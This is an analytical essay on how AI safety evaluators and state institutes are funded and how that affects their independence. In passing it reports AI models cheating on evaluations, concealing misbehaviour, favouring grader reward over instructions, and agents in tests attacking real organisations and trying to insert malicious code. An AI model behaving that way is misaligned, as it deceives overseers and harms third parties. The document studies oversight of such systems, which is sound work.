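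These publications are evidence that company researchers can criticise their employers, but they don't show how much remains unpublished. Users had already noticed ChatGPT's flattery, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet, and much of the blame in a report on misuse falls on criminals. Companies can also say very little. According to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023.

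Hagendorff and Meding's older comparison also found little difference between companies and universities. They searched for words such as "fairness", "privacy" and "security", and the shares of company and academic papers containing at least one differed by about three percentage points. Containing one of these words is weak evidence of concern for society, because a purely technical paper on data security would count.

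Company support also makes possible research that universities could not otherwise afford. Aitken and colleagues randomly sampled 100 papers from the 2022 meeting of EMNLP, a leading NLP conference. Eighty-seven used a pre-trained model, meaning one already trained on a large body of text, and companies had produced nearly all such models. Aitken and colleagues cite an estimate of well over $1.3 million for training a model with 11 billion parameters, which was already a modest size in 2023. Without company models, much of this research would not exist, including work that exposes the models' faults.

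This help creates access dependence, which money can only partly remove. A foundation or government can pay for computing power but can't buy records of how millions of people use a chatbot if the company won't share them. Reuel and colleagues found that outsiders covered bias and harmful content in detail but had to rely on developers for facts about energy use and the people who label data. Company papers can also be harder to check. In Aitken and colleagues' sample, 94% of academic papers came with public code, compared with 75% of papers with a company author.

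### Comparing conclusions about the same model

No published study appears to compare conclusions about the same AI system by funder. The closest is by Reuel and colleagues, who scored 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders, on seven topics such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. Scores ran from 0, for no mention of the topic, to 3, for enough detail to understand the evaluation properly. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

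Part of that gap probably comes from the method, because Reuel and colleagues found outside evaluations by searching for each topic, whereas developers' reports scored zero for every topic they left out. The scores also measure detail, not whether the results were favourable or correct, so a company could score 3 for a thorough report on a badly chosen test.

A better study could follow Oostrom's work on antidepressants and compare evaluations of the same product. Researchers would choose one version of a model and one question, such as how often it gives dangerous instructions when users try to get round its safeguards. They would collect every evaluation that addresses the question, rate how reassuring each one is, and repeat this for many models and questions. A simple model of the ratings would be:

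r = s + b + e

Here r is an evaluation's rating, s is the typical rating for that model and question, b is the average difference associated with a type of funder, and e is everything else. Since s accounts for how safe evaluators generally consider the model, companies could not appear biased merely because they had paid for tests of safer models.

The comparison would need finer categories of funder than "industry" and "other". A company may run a test itself, pay an outsider to run it, or supply only access, and these could have different effects. Governments, foundations with no stake in AI companies, and donors with shares in them also need separate categories. The researchers should check authors' CVs and grant records, because papers omit many ties. Whoever rates the evaluations should not know who paid for them, and should rate the results separately from the wording of the conclusions.

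Differences in time and access would be harder to handle. A team with two days and the public version of a model will find fewer dangers than one with two months and the safeguards switched off. Adjusting for these differences would make the comparison fairer in one sense, but could also hide the funder's influence, since companies often set both the time and the access. The study should report results with and without the adjustment.

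A comparison by funder would also need a way to find unpublished evaluations and to establish which results are right. Researchers could begin with models that anyone can download, because they could rerun a random sample of the tests without a company's permission. They would still need many evaluations. Suppose that 60% of independently funded evaluations are reassuring and 76% of company-funded ones are, a gap like the one Cochrane found for drugs. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, researchers would need roughly 130 evaluations in each group, and more if the same few teams had produced most of them. There may not yet be that many evaluations funded only by foundations.

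Identifying neglected topics requires a different study design, because a comparison of published evaluations includes only questions that somebody asked. A panel with no ties to the funders could list the important questions about a new model before anyone publishes on it, and mark those whose answers might embarrass its developer, a government or a donor. A year or two later, researchers could check which of these questions each type of funder had paid someone to study. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company. A similar comparison before and after researchers' first company grant would help to show whether the money changed what they studied or went to people who were already studying those topics.

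## Case reports: how outside evaluators of AI companies are paid

There are not yet enough AI evaluations to compare by funder, so for now the best evidence comes from individual evaluators and the terms they work under. METR, Transluce and Apollo Research all study models from the same few companies. METR refuses the companies' money, Transluce accepts gifts from the companies' employees, and Apollo charges for its work.

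### Donations, employees' gifts and fees

METR also turns down donations from AI companies' employees, including gifts that an employee directs but someone else makes. Otherwise, an engineer with valuable shares could give through a charitable fund and never appear among the donors. METR calls independent funding crucial to its freedom to pursue the research it finds most promising.

The rule doesn't exclude everyone with an interest in METR's findings, since a donor can own AI shares without working for an AI company. METR would also have a conflict of interest if it ever judged the performance of the UK AI Security Institute or the European AI Office, because it receives income from both.

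Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and builds tools for inspecting them, accepts donations from AI company employees and discloses them. In 2025 it got 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted gifts, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. The companies themselves gave nothing. Transluce rejects money that would give a funder editorial control or put a subject off limits. Nobody with a significant financial interest in an AI company, including shares owned by a spouse or dependant, may evaluate that company's models. The policy lets Transluce charge companies for evaluations if both sides disclose the payment, but Transluce had not done so by November 2026.

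A gift from an Anthropic employee gives the company less power than a fee would, because its managers can't cancel the gift. How much pressure the donors could exert depends on how the giving was divided among them, which the percentages don't show. If fifty people gave the 32%, losing one of them would hardly matter, but if one person gave most of it, that donor would matter as much as a large client. The combined 38% may understate how much came from people who profit from the two companies, because Transluce counts only donors who worked for a company when they gave. The figure would exclude someone who left Anthropic in March and donated in April while still owning shares.

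Transluce, which received nearly a third of its 2025 revenue from staff at OpenAI's main rival, has now agreed to examine OpenAI from the inside. The reviews of sweetened drinks suggest that a rival's money may slant findings against the company being examined, so the influences of the two groups of donors do not simply cancel out. However, Transluce's policy requires it to disclose money from a competitor's employees alongside its results.

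Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. It argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay, and it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market rate. It refuses pay that depends on the outcome of an evaluation, as well as any other grants or investments from the organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in an organisation do not take part in evaluating it. In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter.

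When evaluators charge for their work, companies bear the cost of checking their own products, and evaluators can grow without having to win over donors. But a ban on pay that depends on results protects only the current contract, and a client can still quietly give the next one to another evaluator. OpenAI also promises in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) never to tie payment to results. It offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline.

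### Why donations do not end access dependence

An evaluator that wants to test an unreleased model has to accept the company's terms, whoever pays for the work. OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts with evaluators. One requires an evaluator to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything from the work, and treats everything the evaluator produces with an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. Another clause makes the contract's terms confidential, so under that wording an evaluator would need permission to disclose them. A looser extract lets researchers publish noncommercial results without asking if the model is already public, and ends most of the confidentiality after two years.

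METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows unusually clearly how such terms work. OpenAI provided the finished model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about its main safety claims and told METR about incidents inside the company. OpenAI's communications and legal staff then had to approve METR's post.

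METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check its evaluation only for confidential material, and says it changed neither its conclusions nor its tone after the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". It still defended the arrangement, arguing that companies can share more technical detail when they know it will stay confidential, and that formal oversight would have slowed an early experiment.

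METR also needed OpenAI's help to reach its conclusions. It mainly measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. Sol tried to cheat so often that this measure became unreliable. The estimate was about 11 hours if the cheating attempts counted as failures, more than 270 if they counted as successes, and 71 (with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400) if they were left out. METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that Sol was not significantly ahead of other models. Those scores may well have been right, but METR could not have reached the same judgement without trusting the company it was evaluating.

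More donations would not have solved this problem. A foundation could pay for the model use that companies now give METR free, but it can't buy the raw reasoning of an unreleased model or a list of a company's internal incidents. METR was free to publish the parts of its work that used only information that had since become public. Donors could have paid for roughly those parts without OpenAI's cooperation, but the rest needed its consent. Larger donations might even make an evaluator more dependent on companies, since one with thirty people studying unreleased models loses more when a company shuts it out than one with three.

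Because METR is funded by donations, it can refuse a company's terms, tell the public why and still pay its staff, whereas a firm that lives on fees may have to sign. Working with several companies also helps, because one that refused to take part would stand out. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave access to their most capable internal models, and METR stated that the report disclosed any important omissions that a company required. But any of the four could still refuse to take part unless it agreed by contract to give up that right or a law required it to admit auditors.

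### The move inside the companies

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested a model shortly before its release, through the same kind of connection that customers use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A model can do serious harm while only the company's staff are using it, and much of the risk depends on the company's procedures and controls. The behaviour behind the July attack on Hugging Face arose well before the final version of the model, so a last-minute test could not have caught it. Apollo was preparing to offer embedded evaluation when it published the paper, so it stood to gain if readers agreed. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit, had reached a similar conclusion eight days earlier in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which recommends continuous access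 and detailed public reports at least every three months.

By then the companies had made promises. Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators with the access of an employee, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, followed on September 12. On September 18 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which also links to posts by Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. The letter sets five conditions:

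- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts. No AI company owns or governs them, has other significant business with them, or makes any payment depend on their findings.
- Each company admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can speak freely to the company's board and publish their findings, evidence and terms. The company gets a limited time to ask for redactions, and only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
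- Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that will continue even after such findings.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

Only the fourth condition deals with the rehiring problem, and the letter doesn't say who would provide the funding. The signatories include the heads of Transluce and FAR.AI and a member of METR's policy staff, who have a professional interest in more access for evaluators. They also include Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and many other academics with less to gain.

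OpenAI published its priorities and principles for assessors on September 22. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle was giving the company time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. On November 16, OpenAI named four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main published terms |
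|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding success | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
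| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site from early December, with a public report |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment and workspace, but Transluce and its staff accept no payment. OpenAI approves each staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will report which requests OpenAI granted or refused.

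Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. First, OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information", a wider category than the letter would allow. Transluce may say publicly if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Second, Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though its staff will have access to at least one. This restriction is serious because the risk from internal models was a large part of the case for embedding evaluators.

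The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with power over the company will read the unpublished parts. The committee can also hear disputes about access. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but in its own conflict-of-interest policy it counts the OpenAI Foundation as an AI developer, because largely the same people govern the Foundation and the company.

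Apollo's terms differ somewhat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. This rule protects OpenAI from one employee's mistake or grudge, but it also lets the company hold back a true statement by declining to confirm it, although Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI declined. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential to the agreement.

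These rights to describe the terms are probably the biggest improvement on the 2025 contracts, which made the terms secret. A reader who knows that OpenAI removed the evidence for a reassuring conclusion can give that conclusion less weight, even without seeing that evidence.

The access falls well short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would discourage employees who have something awkward to report. OpenAI replied to NPR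 that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to make them, but he suspects the company is retreating from Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. The role also raises a conflict of interest separate from fees or donations. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The prospect of a sale that large would matter far more to a firm's owners than any evaluation fee.

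The agreements treat payment and control separately. Transluce will work at OpenAI without pay, but OpenAI decides who comes in, what they see and which evidence they can publish. A paid evaluator with a guaranteed right to publish could be more independent in practice.

### AEF-1 and its critics

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators, tried to set common terms with AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Its main requirements on independence are that the company being evaluated must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose the conflicts relevant to each evaluation, such as shares in the company or staff who also work there. Evaluators can use a checklist to work through these points. The standard also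 covers access and transparency. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio were early adopters.

Much of this is disclosure, and evaluators apply the standard to themselves, so it can't stop a company from dropping one that follows it.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that even the disclosure rules have large gaps. On the checklist, evaluators state whether any of the staff on an evaluation "simultaneously work" for the company or a direct competitor. They can answer no even if a staff member left the company last month, just finished consulting for it, or has a job offer from it. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

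Bak-Coleman gives three examples. One evaluator on METR's autumn 2026 assessment of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the answer on simultaneous employment was "No". Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the checklist didn't show his earlier job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and later helped write a Transluce report that evaluated an OpenAI model.

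This objection seems right and would be easy to address by extending the question to cover the previous four years and any current job talks. A ban would be harder to justify, since many of the people who understand the most advanced models learned about them at AI companies. The job talks are less damning because Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosures. The checklist did not require METR to disclose this conflict, but a standard should require such disclosures rather than rely on evaluators to volunteer them.

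A competitor's stake is harder to judge. AEF-1 bars control by the company under evaluation but does not expressly bar control by a rival, though the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the rival owns. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the assessment. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for writing treatment guidelines, under which a panel member with links to a competing drug's maker may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations affected. A similar rule in AEF-1 could let a firm funded by a rival do technical work but not write the conclusions.

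Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't deal with evaluators' hope of future access, and that it doesn't require their donors to disclose stakes in AI companies. The first objection is correct, but no conflict-of-interest policy could solve this problem, because the company controls access. The second matters more for a group like METR, whose claim to independence depends on its donors. An evaluator could ask large donors to declare their AI holdings and publish the answers in broad ranges.

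The post goes further and calls the evaluations "clearly captured", but its evidence doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Bak-Coleman shows that several evaluators had undeclared or poorly declared conflicts of interest. This is a reason to trust them less, but it doesn't show that the conflicts changed any findings.

Bak-Coleman describes only one response from the Forum's side. After an earlier post in the series, people involved in the project got in touch and pointed to AEF-1 itself. The detailed objections appeared on December 3, 2026, so the Forum has had little time to answer them.

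### Whether independence shows in the findings

If refusing company money makes a difference, METR's publications should reflect it. METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims about its own safety several times since 2025, and the reviews have become more critical in some respects.

The first review, in October 2025, dealt partly with what Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report. METR (2025) had seen the full text and found the redactions justified on balance. It also obtained further evidence from Anthropic, and both the report and the review were revised several times. An evaluator that helps to improve a document may become reluctant to criticise it. METR later guarded against this by publishing more than one version of its reviews. In March 2026, METR (2026) released separate reviews of the February 11 version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report and the March 3 revision,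 with an appendix explaining how the reviews differed. METR (2026) did the same in May for Anthropic's argument about automated research.

The October 2026 review is the best test because it examined Anthropic's central claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the rating as their best guess but disagreed with much of the reasoning. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of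 the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

Anthropic could have stopped publication of this review or removed any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed only minor wording and some points of method in response to its comments. So an evaluator that depends on a company for access can still publish serious criticism of it. But a veto also discourages people from writing some things in the first place, and outsiders can't tell how often that happens.

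In November METR published two more pieces after a much deeper look inside Anthropic. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research had been low in July, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. This time Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could tell readers when it had. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR shared its broadest conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep rivals from learning how to speed up their own work. This may be a good reason, but readers have to take the conclusions largely on trust, and METR's refusal of company money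 is one of the few grounds for that trust.

Outside scrutiny can also uncover problems before the evaluator reaches any conclusion. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests, and found three. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic discovered a set the search had missed that contained a fourth case. It then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The prospect of an outside reader seems to have helped, though a paid evaluator asking for the same transcripts might have had the same effect.

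Paid evaluators also publish findings that are uncomfortable for developers. Apollo's joint research with OpenAI showed that, as training continues, models can come to favour whatever the system grading them rewards over users' instructions or the stated wishes of OpenAI's leaders. In 2025, outside assessors reviewed OpenAI's method for estimating how dangerous its downloadable models could become if someone retrained them to do harm. OpenAI changed the method in response and explained why it rejected some of the recommendations.

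Neither case is directly comparable to METR's review. Apollo normally charges for its work, but OpenAI may not have paid for each joint project, and research co-written with a company is different from a verdict on its safety claims. Apollo's work also concerned OpenAI, whereas METR's critical review concerned Anthropic. OpenAI has not named the assessors who declined its offer of pay, so readers can't reliably tell which past assessments were paid.

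METR's own record complicates the idea that unpaid evaluators are harsher. In the Sol evaluation, OpenAI had caught the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, and METR took this as a reassuring sign that the company would also notice something worse. That is a reasonable interpretation, and METR added that a future model with fewer visible faults might worry it more, but a sceptic could equally have treated the concealment attempts as bad news. Companies also sometimes deliver warnings themselves. Anthropic raised its own estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the August report that METR reviewed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

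Comparing a few cases can provide only weak evidence about whether payment biases evaluations. The earlier calculation for a larger study assumed that 60% of independently funded evaluations would be reassuring and 76% of company-funded ones. With one evaluation of each kind, the chance that the independent report is critical and the company-funded one reassuring is then 0.40 × 0.76, or about 30%. If payment made no difference and both rates were 60%, the chance would be 0.40 × 0.60, or 24%. Seeing that pattern should therefore raise the odds that money causes bias by a factor of only about 1.27. Two critical reports, which is closer to what METR and Apollo have produced, would be mild evidence against bias, because the chance of getting them would be about 10% with the bias and 16% without it.

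Even those small shifts are justified only if the reports are a fair sample, and they aren't. Companies choose which evaluators to admit, and the published reports would not include an evaluation that a company blocked. METR's criticism may come from its freedom from company money, the temperament of the people who choose to work there, or donors who worry about AI and like to see risks taken seriously, and its review would be the same in each case.

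OpenAI's pilots may soon provide a slightly better comparison. Apollo and Transluce will both examine how well the company's tests detect deceptive models, and Transluce is doing so without payment. But Apollo has four months while Transluce has six weeks, and they will probably have different evidence, so a disagreement between them would be hard to attribute to money. OpenAI could improve the comparison by giving both teams the same transcripts from one released model and letting each publish its conclusions before seeing the other's.

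## Case reports: governments as funders and as subjects of scrutiny

A state institute that tests AI models does not need fees from companies or gifts from donors. But a government has several interests in AI, and its researchers' findings can help or hurt any of them.

### Several interests in one government

Governments increasingly decide who may use advanced models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the US administration took over from Anthropic and OpenAI the choice of which organisations get their newest models. The story came from two unnamed people who spoke to CNBC, and a White House official denied that the government approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, a repost of CNBC's article). An administration that has restricted or allowed a model has a reason to prefer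 test results that support its decision.

Governments also buy and use AI, and their agencies may disagree about a supplier. In spring 2026 the Pentagon was treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk while the National Security Agency was reportedly using the company's Mythos Preview model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). An agency that relies on a model would rather not learn that the model is unsafe, while one in dispute with the supplier might welcome that finding. Government funding can therefore bias findings in either direction, depending on which agency pays.

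A third interest is the success of national companies. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI tests models from the same American companies it is meant to protect from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

Ministers also answer to voters, so they have reason to want evidence that existing policy works. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the chair of the House of Commons science committee wrote to the minister for AI to ask whether voluntary commitments from companies were still enough and what companies have to report after such an incident (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). If a public institute found the voluntary system inadequate, its own minister would have a harder time answering those questions.

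### How government funders press researchers

No survey appears to have asked AI safety researchers about pressure from government funders, but surveys from other fields are useful. In *Evaluation under contract* (2014), the LSE GV314 Group, a team of staff and students at the London School of Economics, questioned academics who had evaluated policies for the British government. Of the 357 they emailed, 204 (57%) replied.

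Over half the academics (52%) said that officials had asked for at least one substantial change to the draft, meaning a change to the interpretation of their findings or the weight given to them. One wrote of "a huge pressure to spin findings to fit their agenda". Of the 89 asked for changes, 74% reached a compromise, 20% made the changes and 5% refused.

These requests don't seem to have produced more favourable reports. Among academics who received no request, 46% wrote reports that supported the policy, compared with 52% of those who compromised and 15% of the 13 who simply complied. But officials may ask for changes mainly when a draft is critical. If so, the requests could have softened many reports without making them supportive overall, and the survey couldn't detect this effect.

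The results were much more clearly associated with who set the research questions. Of the 43 reports where the academics set the questions themselves, 23% supported the policy, compared with 50% of the 80 where the government set them and 57% of the 44 where the two sides worked together. The gap between the first group and the others is unlikely to be due to chance, though departments might let academics set the questions more often when a policy is already in trouble.

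Several academics described how a study's design can favor the government whose policy it evaluates. One team could not compare the government's scheme with a realistic control group. In another study, officials replaced the sample of places to visit, which brought in more people who agreed with the policy. The researchers could then report exactly what they found and still give a more favorable picture of the policy than a fair test would.

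State AI institutes have the same weakness. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. AISI's work on hacking and biological weapons may be excellent, but people who care about bias in public services will need someone else to study it.

The GV314 Group argues that the damage is limited because academics' careers depend on a reputation for integrity and because government departments employ research managers who stand between the researchers and the policy officials. The first protection is weaker for researchers inside a state institute. Consistent with this, the group coded published evaluations and found that 62% of those by in-house government researchers were positive, compared with 52% of those by academics, although the difference was not statistically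 significant.

The academics were also reporting their own conduct, and few people like to admit giving in. Many of their names came from published reports, so the survey probably missed some work that departments had suppressed.

Health research offers a comparison between types of funder. For *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021) contacted researchers who had published 208 trials of ways to improve diet, exercise, sexual health and similar behaviour. Researchers from 104 trials replied. Of the 98 who answered the questions on suppression, 18 (18%) said a funder had tried at least once to delay, alter or suppress findings, or had pressured them in a related way. Most often, the funder was reluctant to publish results it considered unfavourable.

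| Funder of the trial | Authors reporting pressure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Government agency with other duties, such as a ministry or council | 9 | 28% |
| Government agency that only funds research | 5 | 19% |
| Company | 0 | 0% |
| Philanthropy | 0 | 0% |
| Unknown | 1 | 10% |

The remaining three cases involved trials with several kinds of funder. The table is not good evidence in favour of private donors, because it makes companies look good too, and companies are known to have held back the results of antidepressant trials. Few of the trials had only company or philanthropic money, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The gap between the two kinds of government agency may be real, since a ministry that runs a programme has more to lose from a bad result than a research council does, but it could also be due to chance.

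The 18% figure is uncertain because some authors did not reply. The rate would be 9% if none of them had experienced pressure and 59% if all of them had. McCrabb and colleagues suspect that 18% is too low, because a trial that a funder suppressed completely would not have been in the sample.

Earlier surveys had similar results. In Australia, 21% of public health researchers said that a government funder had suppressed their work in the previous five and a half years. In Canada, 24% of federal scientists said someone had asked them to leave findings out of a report. Among Australian ecologists, 34% of those working for government reported suppression, compared with 30% in industry and 5% at universities. The last survey is the most relevant to state AI institutes because it compares employers rather than funders, and the institutes' researchers are mostly government staff.

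Delaying research can do as much harm as censoring it. An inquiry by Stephen Sedley, a retired judge, found that Britain's Department of Health deliberately held back research on minimum alcohol prices until after Parliament had made an important decision about them. An AI evaluation could lose its value even faster, because companies replace their models every few months.

### State institutes and the companies they test

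Britain's AISI has described its funding as £66 million a year, and the Treasury has promised it more. The American institute began with about $10 million from Congress for 2024. The British institute therefore seems limited less by money than by its lack of legal power to make a company hand over a model.

AISI relies on voluntary arrangements with AI companies. It lists a research agreement with Google DeepMind, a partnership with Microsoft on testing, and continuing work with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models. These arrangements give it far more access than most outsiders have, but a company can end them.

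Another government can also limit the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) access to new models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the stated aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies." Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, adds that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

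The administration reversed its decision in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days and concludes that AISI can no longer take its access for granted. Under the rehiring formula, AISI has no fee to lose, but it could lose access for reasons unrelated to its findings.

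Access can also fall short when everyone cooperates. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards against misuse for hacking. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version, so the public had to take OpenAI's word for it, as Transformer points out.

Some evidence suggests that this dependence has not made AISI timid. On September 28, with the American request still in force, AISI published a finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. In July it had reported that models cheated in all of its hacking tests. An institute protecting its relationship with OpenAI would probably have chosen a quieter moment to publish the September result, although outsiders can't know what AISI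 decided not to publish.

AISI's grant programme, the Alignment Project, is another tie between AISI and AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft contribute to the programme, whose first round supports 60 research projects. Company money is not much of a concern for basic alignment research, but AISI also tests the contributors' models. A harsh evaluation could now lead a company to stop contributing to the programme as well as withdraw access to its models. AISI could ease this worry by publishing each company's contribution and having a separate body raise the money.

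Cavanaugh and Camilleri's proposal for AISI's future would give it another interest, because they want it to help British firms that evaluate AI to grow and win government contracts. They say this industry, in which they include Apollo Research, already contributes more than £1 billion a year to the economy. The proposal might produce more good evaluators. But an institute meant to promote these firms would find it awkward to say that one of them had done poor work, much as CAISI would find it awkward to criticise an American developer.

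The choice of CAISI's director has become political. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, was reportedly preparing to start the job in spring 2026 when the Commerce Department changed its mind. Transformer reports that the department instead chose Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science. The reports don't establish why, and a government might reasonably hesitate to put a former employee of two AI companies in charge of testing them. But if the department can drop an official during the first week's paperwork, that official would have little protection from it later.

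CAISI's published findings sometimes suit the US government. In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AISI reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American models at hacking. The finding may well be correct, and AISI's involvement makes it more credible because Britain has less reason to promote American companies. Joint testing by states with different interests is a safeguard that needs no private money, though it works poorly when one state can cut off the other's access.

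### Who investigates the institute

On July 28, 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AI agents that AISI was testing had acted against real people and organisations, and one had tried to get malicious code into a public software project. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm.

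AISI was therefore both the public's expert on dangerous AI behaviour and the operator of a test that had gone wrong. It investigated itself and published a fairly frank account by August 6. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. It had also set up some of the tasks wrongly, had no live monitoring designed for the test, and had been too slow to reconsider the risks as models improved.

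AISI also describes itself as "a capable organisation with strong safety practices". Nobody outside AISI has published an assessment that would let a reader judge whether this is true. AISI also searched for earlier incidents itself, scanning about 40,000 old transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Several others have looked at parts of the incident or could do so, but each has a tie to somebody involved:

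- The National Cyber Security Centre helped AISI improve its security before it resumed most of its paused tests, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes. The centre belongs to the same government.
- Anthropic, whose Mythos 5 model took 17 of the 19 actions, planned its own study of the transcripts. It has an interest in tracing the behaviour to AISI's test conditions, while AISI has an interest in tracing it to the model.
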